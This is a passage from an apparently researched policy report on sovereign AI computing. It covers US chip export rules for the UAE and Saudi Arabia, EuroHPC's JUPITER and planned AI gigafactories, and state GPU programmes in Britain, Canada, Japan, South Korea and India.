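In November 2025, six months after the agreement, the US government authorised the first large purchases. The Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 88,000 H100e. A Reuters report carried by KFGO estimated the value of 35,000 chips at $1 billion, while Epoch AI's price range gives $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The chips authorised for G42 would fill about half of the first 200 megawatts of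 the Abu Dhabi campus, so the campus always needed further approvals.

The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish those requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours the exports, urged it to publish them. Without the text, outsiders can't tell, for example, whether Humain must report who rents its chips or only where they are.

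### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for the widest exceptions to US licensing. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule treats advanced chips separately, contrary to some press reports that described it as a general release of AI chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE but exempted recipients on an approved list. The exemption applies only if the recipient of the shipment and every end user are on the list.

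The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the full terms. Some recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that covers certain military and dual-use goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | STA for other goods? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
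| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to favour applications | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | No, unless BIS adds them | No, unless BIS adds them | Not applicable |

Exporters still need a licence to ship to MGX, although Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* lists it beside G42 and Core42 as a beneficiary. Government agencies are approved to receive chips for their own use, but this approval doesn't cover contractors, grantees or state-owned corporations such as a state oil company.

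Companies apply to BIS to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that buyers with a Chinese parent company still need a licence wherever they are, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site for law firms' commentary.

If G42 and Core42 are not US companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply again to keep their status. BIS did not define "US company" in the rule. Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the Jerusalem Post. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reported in September that G42's executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. G42, the UAE's main vehicle for sovereign AI, may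 therefore have to become majority American-owned to keep buying chips freely.

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States and its own trade controls. It also wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years, and the Jerusalem Post reports that they went directly to the White House after the campaign began. The UAE's military help probably decided the timing, since most of the other reasons had applied for a year or more.

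The rule took effect without a public comment period because export controls are exempt from the requirement to hold one. BIS expects it to remove about 50 licence applications a year. The number is small because one application can cover thousands of chips.

### How Saudi Arabia's position differs

Saudi Arabia is not in Country Group A:5, and Humain has no licence-free status. The July list covers only the UAE, so it lets Amazon send Nvidia chips without a licence to its Abu Dhabi subsidiary but not to Riyadh. Exporters to either country must also check the further chip rule BIS issued in November 2026.

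Mohammed Soliman, a technology and geopolitics analyst, told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from global and local investors for data centres and plans a stock market listing in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Humain also has a financial motive, because the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state money. The listing alone would not make Humain American, and Humain has announced no plan to sell a majority stake to American investors.

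Humain also plans to attract tenants through a venture fund of at least $10 billion, which it says will back only companies that agree to run some of their computing in Saudi data centres or base staff in the kingdom. If the fund works, Humain would have customers it chose itself as well as those that come through partners such as AWS.

### What the Iran war changed

Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the UAE in early March 2026, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Hancock describes these as the first military attacks to target and disrupt a large American technology company's data centres. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions and warned of a "prolonged" recovery. In July, Iran announced missile strikes on two Amazon sites in Bahrain, and satellite images showed that both had been hit.

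The Abu Dhabi campus was an obvious target too. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that Iran's armed forces published a video in April that named Stargate and showed the site on a map beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where the United States stations aircraft. By September the UAE was revising the campus's design. Four people familiar with the project told Cornwell and colleagues that the remaining capacity would probably go to a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences and underground halls. Stan adds that the options included blast-resistant concrete and placing the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the new plan or how it would affect cost and timing.

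Dispersing the chips would protect them but make them harder to count from satellite images, especially at underground sites. American officials checking for diversion would also have more places to visit.

Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that walls and server protection would add about 5 to 7 per cent to a data centre's cost. Tunnels and missile defence would presumably cost far more. The greater financial risk may be that tenants hesitate. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Investors and analysts interviewed for Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) expected Europe to gain as businesses spread their data over more locations.

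The Middle East Institute argues that Iran failed to frighten investors away. Khazna has completed its first two buildings, which supports that view, but construction was well advanced when the war began. Decisions about the other 4.8 gigawatts will be a better test. An adviser to data centre operators in the region told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while some foreign investors were continuing and others were waiting.

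### Whether the deals bind the Gulf to the United States

Supporters at the Middle East Institute see the contest with China as a "compute marathon", in which the country that can use the most computing wins. They argue that the United States needs partners with money, land and energy, and that exports keep those partners on American technology. Soliman argues more narrowly that G42 and Humain want to stay in the American system and are willing to change their ownership to do so.

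Some critics worry that the Gulf states' interests could change. The UAE once balanced between Washington and Beijing and could do so again, this time with a large stock of American chips. Others doubt that the chips will be secure even if the UAE stays aligned with Washington. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said help against Iran did not show that the UAE could "keep a data center secure".

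The supporters' strongest argument concerns future deliveries. G42 will need newer chips to keep the Abu Dhabi campus competitive, and it will lose its exemption in April 2027 unless BIS renews it or G42 becomes an American company. BIS can also change the list as quickly as it wrote it.

The approval is a weak control because it covers only the receipt of chips. BIS set no limit on how many G42 could buy before April 2027, and the rule does not require G42 to return any if its approval lapses. In practice, purchases are limited by the space available. Khazna's newly completed 300 megawatts, including the site in Ajman, could hold about 93,000 to 130,000 GB300s, roughly three times the number that the US authorised in November 2025. If G42 filled that space before the deadline, the threat of withholding the next shipment would take longer to work.

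The terms for government agencies give critics a better argument than the terms for G42. Under the July rule, the UAE's ministries and armed forces can receive chips with no expiry date, and they do not have to use an American operator or accept American tenants. The rule would therefore allow an entirely Emirati-run government cluster on the scale of the campus, though there is no public sign that the UAE is building one.

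Sobolik's objection is hard to test because the security conditions from November 2025 are secret. The evidence BIS cited in July mostly concerns the movement of goods: the UAE's trade controls, its work with American officials against smuggling and the presence of a US export control officer. That evidence is relevant to diversion but is little help in judging whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model from a server in Abu Dhabi.

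Selling G42 to American investors would strengthen Washington's legal claim over the company, but the effect would depend on who ran it afterwards. Sheikh Tahnoun could keep considerable influence through a minority stake, special voting rights or his government office, and its buildings would remain in the UAE.

US AI companies also depend on Gulf money. State-backed Gulf investors hold significant stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and MGX raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest funds ever devoted to AI. Cutting off the UAE's chips would put that funding at risk. Some members of Congress also object to financial ties between Sheikh Tahnoun and President Trump. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the July decision "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest.

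Congress may narrow the terms. After Jensen Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, Hancock reported that leading members of both parties were pressing to add chip-control bills to the annual defence act. Soliman expected the existing Gulf deals to survive because they are based on agreements between governments. The critics' fears apply less to Saudi Arabia for now, since Humain still needs US permission to go beyond its 35,000 chips.

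## Europe, Britain and Canada: public supercomputers and subsidised private clusters

Unlike the planned Gulf campuses, Europe's largest public AI machine is publicly owned and operated, its users are mostly academic, and the main American role is to supply the technology. It is much smaller than the clusters of American AI companies. The European Union's plan for larger facilities, called "AI gigafactories", relies on private owners and allows American tenants.

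### How EuroHPC buys and runs a supercomputer

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a legal body through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. Its 2021 regulation sets out how EuroHPC buys its largest machines. A computing centre applies to host one, with a promise from its government to pay whatever the EU does not. EuroHPC's governing board picks a centre and signs a hosting agreement with it before EuroHPC starts buying the machine.

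The EU pays up to half of a supercomputer's purchase price and up to half of its running costs. EuroHPC owns the machine and the hosting centre operates it. After at least five years, EuroHPC's board can sell the machine, scrap it, or transfer it to the centre for its remaining value. For machines meant mainly for industry, the EU pays up to 35 per cent of the purchase price. Private partners pay the rest and can become co-owners in return.

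No American company needs to own or operate anything under this model. The board can also restrict suppliers for security reasons, but this is of little use for AI chips while nearly all competitive ones are American.

### JUPITER

JUPITER is at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a public research centre in western Germany. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and an EU commissioner inaugurated it in September 2025. EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) says it has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class GPU with an Nvidia CPU. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, an entry in the world ranking of supercomputers, lists 4,801,344 cores. The ranking counts 204 cores per GH200 (72 CPU cores and 132 GPU units), so the machine has exactly 23,536 chips.

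EuroHPC puts JUPITER at around 24,000 H100e. Halving the machine's advertised AI speed of 80 exaflops (80 × 10^18 operations per second) to remove sparsity, then dividing by the speed of an H100, gives a lower figure of 20,200. The gap may arise because the chips run slightly below their top speed.

Jupiter's core budget was €500 million. According to Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, EuroHPC paid €250 million, while the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid €125 million each. About €273 million ($315 million) went to the European companies Eviden and ParTec for hardware, software and services. heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* reports that the €500 million also covers the data centre and several years of electricity.

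That price comes to about $13,400 per chip with the servers included, less than Epoch AI's estimate for an H100 alone. The budget formula given earlier would give only 6,100 to 8,400 H100s for $315 million, about a third of the true number. The suppliers presumably gave a large discount, and analysts who estimate chip counts from budgets could undercount the chips in other public supercomputers in the same way.

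JUPITER is less European than the involvement of Eviden and ParTec suggests. Nvidia supplies the chips, network, compiler and mathematical software, and Red Hat, another American company, supplies the operating system. Jülich plans to add a module with European-designed processors, but the AI work will stay on Nvidia's hardware.

JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity because it measures the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, and AI companies mostly don't enter their clusters.

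### Who gets the computing time

EuroHPC and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an association of Germany's three national centres, jointly allocate time on JUPITER. Researchers apply through calls for proposals. Companies get access mainly through "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with extra staff and services for businesses. JUPITER's AI factory has a budget of about €55 million and its own module for running trained models, according to JARA's *Europe's AI Booster*.

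LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, from the Finnish host of another EuroHPC machine, describes the industrial track as free for start-ups and small AI companies, while other industrial users can pay. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), from the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives the limits:

| Access mode | GPU-hours | Longest period | Decision | Largest grant, as chips running non-stop for the longest period |
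|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 3 months | 2 working days | 2 |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 3 months | 4 working days | 23 |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million | 12 months | Peer review, 2 weeks after the cut-off date | 274 |

The staff check Playground and Fast Lane requests only for technical feasibility. For Large Scale requests, an industry group also judges innovation and impact.

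A company can use the largest grant, equivalent to 274 chips for a year, in three months on about 1,100 chips. SK Telecom's A.X K1, the Korean model described earlier, took about 73 days to train on 1,024 to 1,536 chips, according to CNAS, or 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU-hours. A European start-up with the largest grant could therefore attempt a national model of that kind, though it couldn't compete with an American laboratory that has hundreds of thousands of chips.

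Industrial innovation is also limited to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share of computing time, according to a summary from the ADR Association (2025). If EuroHPC's share of JUPITER's time is half, like its share of the funding, companies can use at most 15 per cent of the machine, or about 3,500 chips.

EuroHPC oversaw 19 AI factories by July 2026, but this is not a count of new machines. *EuroHPC AI Factories* (Axner, 2026) listed ten that were still waiting for new systems in January, several of them at the procurement or preparation stage. EuroHPC's own statements can also be misleading. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, July 2026) named the French machine Alice Recoque among the supercomputers it had "already deployed", although in November EuroHPC expected it to arrive in 2027.

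### What a gigafactory would be

The gigafactories would use a different model, in which private consortia pay to build and run the sites and public bodies buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets out two sizes:

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum at opening | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
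| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the opening phase, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money if the next budget allows, per project | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The EU has committed €1 billion across the seven projects and may add €4 billion from its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Participating countries must at least match the EU's money. EuroHPC expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion.

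The EU's share also can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, a limit that may matter more than the headline amounts. A large project would need €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion. If equipment makes up about two-thirds of the total cost, as in Epoch AI's breakdown, a €5 billion site would qualify for less than €600 million.

The minimum sizes add up to 220,000 H100e at opening, about what G42's two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold. After expansion they add up to 600,000, less than half the projected size of a single American site, xAI's Colossus 2.

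But the finished gigafactories could be much larger than their minimums. The power requirements fit H100s almost exactly, since 120 and 150 megawatts of IT power would run about 83,000 and 104,000 of them. EuroHPC wants bidders to install the newest chips, and by Humain's figures the same power would run enough Nvidia Rubins to provide about 318,000 and 398,000 H100e. Seven sites filled that way would total roughly 2.5 million H100e. Bidders can ask to provide less power, though, so the 600,000 is the only size EuroHPC has required.

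### American suppliers and tenants

A company or public body under EU control must coordinate each project, and the operator must be established in an EU country. Qualified staff of the operator or the coordinator must run critical services inside the EU, and operational data must stay there. Bidders also need a plan for European-controlled software within four years of opening, but European chips are optional.

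These rules would keep American companies from running the core site day to day, but American cloud companies can still be "anchor customers", large tenants whose contracts help to finance the building. These tenants can run their own blocks of chips and serve their own customers, and their services are exempt from the general sovereignty conditions. But EuroHPC requires users to be screened across the whole site, including the tenants' parts, and a public oversight body must approve access for foreign users who raise security concerns.

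*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, an opinion piece from the digital policy group Open Future (2026), argues that the companies big enough to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to include those whose dominance it is meant to reduce. EuroHPC responds that bidders must present a timetable for moving to a broader base of European customers. But the private owners will have borrowed against the early contracts and may not be eager to replace a reliable American tenant with many small European ones.

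After the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure "seamless access" to hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The letters may help with delivery dates, but because they come from companies, they can't stop BIS from changing its licensing rules.

### Where the gigafactories stood in December 2026

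In early December 2026 EuroHPC had selected no consortium and no gigafactory was running.

The EU announced the programme in February 2025 and received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites in 16 countries, as Dale reports. In November 2025, Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* forecast a formal call by the end of the year and construction as early as 2026. The EU made the necessary change to the EuroHPC regulation in January 2026. EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July, by which time 18 EU countries had signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*.

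The first deadline was 12 November. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had extended it to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of offers is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for large contracts usually submit near the deadline, which was still three weeks away. The next delay, on 5 November, is more telling, because EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium-sized projects to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit money. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept 3 December for the large projects and told everyone who had started or submitted a tender to enter it again.

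Some of the bidders are publicly known. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a group of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, with sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia and a Swedish location still to be chosen. Under the tender rules, one of those sites must reach 75,000 H100e alone. Nscale could not be the coordinator because it is British. The Spanish group includes Telefónica, the bank Santander, the Catalan government and a state technology company. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

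EuroHPC plans to choose the winners in early 2027, which will be difficult for the medium-sized projects. The winners must open within 18 months of signing, so a consortium that signs in spring 2027 could open as late as autumn 2028, more than three and a half years after the announcement. The public bodies begin paying only when the site passes a technical audit and opens.

### Mistral's private route

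Mistral, the Paris company that develops Europe's best-known AI models, is buying its own chips. In June 2025 it announced a cloud service with Nvidia, starting with 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 GB300s for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, which it hoped to start up by mid-2026. The 13,800 chips probably count towards the 18,000 announced earlier.

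The 13,800 chips amount to about 35,000 H100e, roughly one and a half times JUPITER's capacity and more than the minimum at which a medium gigafactory can open. Mistral needed a loan and a supplier, but not the EU regulation, tender and funding from several parliaments that a gigafactory requires. Mistral owns and operates the cluster and is its main user, so it can devote all of it to one training run without applying to a committee for 2.4 million GPU-hours.

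Private ownership gives the French state no right to the computing time, and the investors aren't always European. Dale reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX was in talks in 2025 to invest in Mistral and was backing a planned one-gigawatt campus in France. From Washington's perspective, Mistral and JUPITER are in much the same position, because both involve a European operator that will eventually need to replace its Nvidia chips.

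### Britain

Britain runs a smaller public programme much like EuroHPC's. Its AI Research Resource is a group of machines for researchers, start-ups and public bodies. The largest is Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol hosts and operates with £225 million of government money. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s (Dale gives 5,000), or about 5,400 H100e, less than a quarter of JUPITER's total.

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government planned to spend £100 million on chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. The Labour government elected in 2024 cut its predecessor's promised AI funding, then reversed the cuts less than a year later with £1 billion for AI computing by 2030 and £750 million for a new national supercomputer. It also set a target of expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty Isambard-AIs would total about 109,000 H100e, roughly the minimum size of a large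 gigafactory.

The government expects private companies to build most of the rest, in "AI growth zones" with faster planning approval and better access to power. Applicants needed a connection of at least 500 megawatts, or a plan for one, and local authorities submitted more than 200 bids. Growth zones give the government no ownership of the chips. Many investors in British data centres are American, including the private equity firm Blackstone, with a $13 billion site in north-east England, and Oracle, with $5 billion over five years. Nscale and a few other British companies have plans of their own. A growth zone is therefore little help in counting chips outside US control until the operator of each site is known.

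### Canada

Canada's government announced a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy worth up to C$2 billion in December 2024. Up to C$1 billion is for public machines, including a new national supercomputer. Another C$700 million is for commercial and academic data centres, and C$300 million helps smaller companies pay for computing time.

Canada's public supercomputers running in 2025 are small. Four university systems that opened that year, Fir, Nibi, Rorqual and Trillium, have about 1,500 Nvidia H100s between them. The universities own and operate the systems, which Canadian researchers use.

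The first big commercial award went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models. The government promised it up to C$240 million to buy computing in a new Canadian data centre, which the American cloud company CoreWeave would build and run. The arrangement keeps the work in Canada, but US law would apply directly to CoreWeave, which would control the servers.

| System | Owner | Operator | Main users | H100e | Status |
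|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | EuroHPC | Jülich | Researchers, some companies | 20,000–24,000 | Running |
| Seven EU gigafactories | Private consortia | EU-based operators | Public buyers, companies, possibly US clouds | At least 600,000 | Planned |
| Mistral, near Paris | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral and its customers | About 35,000 | Contracted; start planned for mid-2026 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | University of Bristol | British researchers | 5,400 | Running |
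| Four Canadian systems | Universities | Universities | Canadian researchers | About 1,500 | Running |
| Cohere's Canadian capacity | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | Cohere | Not disclosed | Contracted |
| Colossus 2, United States | xAI | xAI | xAI | 1.4 million | Epoch AI's 2026 projection |

### Too small, too slow or underused?

The criticism that these systems are too small is hard to dispute if the aim is to train models that compete with the best American ones. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and the four Canadian systems together have about 2 per cent of the computing power projected for Colossus 2, and they divide it among many users. The defence is that most of those users never wanted to train a frontier model. A climate scientist or a medical start-up may need a few dozen chips for a month, and JUPITER can provide them.

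That defence doesn't work for the gigafactories, which EuroHPC designed for "very large AI models". Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion programme had been committed and that the chips would still be American. EuroHPC replies that public purchases will reduce investors' risk and attract more than €20 billion of private money. No one can check this until the bids are public.

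Slow procurement does damage because chips age quickly. JUPITER opened with GPUs from Nvidia's 2022 generation, which Blackwell had already replaced. Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, blamed bureaucracy for holding up the Czech gigafactory project when the Commission moved the deadline again. EuroHPC can fairly reply that it needs each country to commit public money and can't hurry their budgets. It has also tried to limit the harm by letting bidders choose their chips late and tying later prices to performance. But a process that waits for several governments will probably always be slower than taking out a loan, as Mistral did.

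Underuse is the hardest criticism to assess. EuroHPC's regulation requires each hosting centre to send the governing board an audit report every January with data on how access time was used the previous year. The article requiring this does not mention publishing the reports. Even high usage would not disprove the criticism, because free computing attracts users who might not pay for it.

The gigafactories will have to find paying customers for most of their capacity. Open Future argues that the EU is betting both that European demand will grow and that customers will want very large sites of this kind. Bidders must show letters of intent or signed contracts from customers, so the tenders should contain the first solid evidence of demand. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 of the European AI companies that would be the natural customers, supported the plan in a March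 2026 letter to EuroHPC, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). The letter does not commit those companies to buying capacity, however, and few of them could fill even a tenth of a 100,000-chip site.

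## Asia, Latin America and Africa: state purchases, subsidies and shared access

Private companies would own Europe's gigafactories, and public bodies would buy some of the computing. Asian governments began making similar arrangements with companies in 2024, and chips are already running under them. Japan pays part of the cost when domestic cloud companies buy GPUs. South Korea buys the GPUs and has domestic companies run them. In India, companies buy their own GPUs, and the government subsidises the hours that researchers and start-ups rent.

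### Japan: half the cost of a private cluster

Japan's economy ministry, METI, treats cloud computing as a critical supply under a 2022 economic security law, which allows it to pay up to half of what a domestic company spends on AI servers. In April 2024 it promised ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million) to five companies, and a month later it promised up to ¥42.1 billion to SoftBank. The companies own and run the chips and sell the computing at their own prices, so the ministry neither owns nor rents the hardware. CNAS still counts METI's cloud programme as sovereign infrastructure.

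The largest April award, ¥50.1 billion, went to Sakura Internet, a web-hosting company in Osaka that planned to spend about ¥100 billion on roughly 10,000 Nvidia GPUs by early 2028. It installed the first 2,000, all H100s, in 2024. SoftBank moved faster. In July 2025 it said it had more than 10,000 GPUs running.

Japan also has a public system, ABCI 3.0, which the national research institute AIST has run near Tokyo since January 2025. Researchers and companies pay for time on its 6,128 Nvidia H200s. An H200 is an H100 with more memory, so ABCI 3.0 provides about 6,100 H100e, slightly more than Britain's Isambard-AI.

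The three systems total at least 18,000 chips. The planned Noetra project, with 27,500 Rubins, would provide about 243,000 H100e, or forty times as much as ABCI 3.0. As in the Gulf, most of the planned computing capacity has not yet been built.

### South Korea: the state buys, companies operate

In October 2025 Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 GPUs. Nam (2026), in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, gives the split: 60,000 for the internet company Naver and 50,000 each for Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the government. A year later an opposition lawmaker, Choi Hyung-doo, obtained figures from the science ministry that showed how little of this was running. Han (2026), in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획"*, reported them:

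| Stage, October 2026 | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Promised to South Korea | 260,000 |
| Of which for the government | 50,000 |
| Government chips under contract or on order | about 32,000 |
| Government chips in service | 13,100 |

The other 210,000 chips, 81 per cent of the total, are company plans that the ministry added together. It has no agreement with the companies and could not give a delivery schedule. SK Telecom expected to begin service in stages from 2029.

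Even the government's own share is unclear. In October the ministry said it had "secured" about 35,000 GPUs, which was the 32,000 under contract converted into Nvidia B200-equivalents. In November the minister publicly gave a figure of about 21,000 B200-equivalents, apparently because officials were counting different sets of chips.

Most of the government's chips come from two rounds of purchases. The costs below include servers and data-centre work, and are converted at about 1,340 won to the dollar.

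| | 2025 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1.5 trillion won ($1.1 billion) | 2.08 trillion won ($1.6 billion) |
| Chips | 10,080 B200s and 3,056 H200s | 7,688 B300s and 2,016 Rubins |
| Computing performance | about 26,000 H100e | about 35,000 H100e |
| Cost per chip | about $86,000 | about $160,000 |
| Operators | NHN Cloud, Kakao, Naver Cloud | Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Elice |
| Status in early December 2026 | Running | Partly delivered, on trial |

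The 2026 chips cost about twelve times as much each as JUPITER's, so applying JUPITER's price to the Korean budget would greatly overestimate the number of chips. Choi (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, reports that the ministry blamed higher memory and storage prices. The newer chips are also faster, and the cost per H100e was almost the same in both rounds, at around $44,000.

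By 8 October the state had paid half of the 2026 contract, but only 2,608 of the 9,704 chips had arrived. The last are due in February 2027. According to Lee (2026), in *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다*, regular service will start in January 2027 on the B300s and in March and June on the Rubins.

Private companies operate the chips, but the state probably owns them. Jeong (2026), in *네이버클라우드, 정부 GPU사업서 사용권 1576장 확보*, reported that Naver Cloud had disclosed a "right to use" 1,576 GPUs through the 2026 round, wording that makes little sense if the company owned them. Across both rounds, the government has 16,832 of roughly 22,800 GPUs for its own programmes, and the operators keep about a quarter of the total through such rights.

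South Korea opened the 2026 tender to foreign companies after excluding them in 2025, according to Choi (2026), *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지*. All three winners were Korean, so the US government has no American operator to give orders to. Nvidia bought a 4.13 per cent stake in Naver in November 2026, but a holding of that size gives it little control.

The government's chips go to teams building national models, to national AI projects and to researchers in companies, universities and institutes. Officials check whether an applicant has the data and staff to use the machines. If a user's GPUs are busy less than 20 per cent of the time for two months in a row, the state can take them back after a hearing.

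That rule is a response to a slow start. Average utilisation was 26.8 per cent in March 2026 and 51.5 per cent in September. The ministry says that even skilled users keep their GPUs busy only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, so by that standard the September figure is close to normal, despite Telecompaper's headline "Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused". The delay is a better criticism, because the 2025 chips took six months to get from contract to users and another five to reach 50 per cent utilisation.

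### The centre and the factory still to come

The government expects to get another 15,000 chips through a National AI Computing Center in Haenam, in the south-west. A new company, jointly owned by public bodies and a private consortium, began building it in August 2026 and plans to open it at the end of 2028. Samsung SDS is the largest shareholder and will run the site. *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"* (Han, 2026) puts the cost at 2.5 trillion won ($1.9 billion) and the power supply at 40 megawatts.

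The 40-megawatt power supply looks small for 15,000 top-end GPUs. With a PUE of 1.4 and the power per chip in Humain's plan, it would run about 12,000 B300s or 8,600 Rubins. However, the 15,000 include Korean-designed accelerators, which may need less power. Start-ups and universities are supposed to get discounts, but Kim (2026) reported in *정부, 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 할인 기준·공공성 확보 장치 '비공개'* that the government would not disclose the criteria.

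State money is also helping to pay for the companies' share of the 260,000 GPUs. In late November 2026 a public investment fund approved 2.2 trillion won, mostly in low-interest loans, for a Hyundai company to buy about 20,000 GPUs (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Approves $1.65 Billion for Hyundai to Buy 20,000 GPUs*). The company will own the chips and lease the computing to Hyundai, Kia and other members of the group, so the state is financing much of a cluster that outside researchers have no right to use.

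After Jensen Huang resigned, Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's deals had been "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". Nvidia told the Korean government that it would still supply all 260,000 GPUs. If Musk is right, the risk of non-delivery is greatest for the company plans with no fixed schedule and least for the 9,704 chips that the state has contracted and half paid for.

### How much computing a national model takes

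A.X K1, SK Telecom's national model, is a rare case with published figures for both the model and the cluster. Of its 519 billion parameters, it uses 33 billion for any one token, or word fragment. SK Telecom trained it from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining was the longest and most expensive stage. In chip-days, its 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s come to between:

- 1,024 × 73 = 74,752
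- 1,536 × 73 = 112,128

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per active parameter per token. For A.X K1 that gives 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is ten times higher. At peak speed the H200s could have done 1.3 to 1.9 × 10^25 operations in 73 days, so the run achieved 10 to 15 per cent of their peak.

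The 10,104 GPUs that the Korean state allocated from its 2025 round amount to about 20,000 H100e, enough for 13 to 20 runs of this size at once if nobody else needed the machines. A programme like South Korea's can therefore support several national models a year, but not a frontier model. Colossus 2, at its projected size, could deliver all of A.X K1's chip-days in about two hours.

SK Telecom used its own GPUs for A.X K1, although the government gave the project grants. Smaller users get far less computing. In a free trial of the new B300s, the state offered each project 8 to 32 chips for 43 days (Choi Hyo-kyung, 2026, *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원*). Even 32 chips for the full period would provide only 3 to 4 per cent of the computing used for A.X K1, which is useful for adapting an existing model or training a small one.

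### India: the state subsidises the hours

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. More than 40 per cent is for computing, according to an analysis that Sahdev (2026) cites in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. The government uses this money to subsidise GPU rental rather than to buy GPUs. Private companies bid to supply them at an hourly price, and the state pays part of the bill when an approved user rents one.

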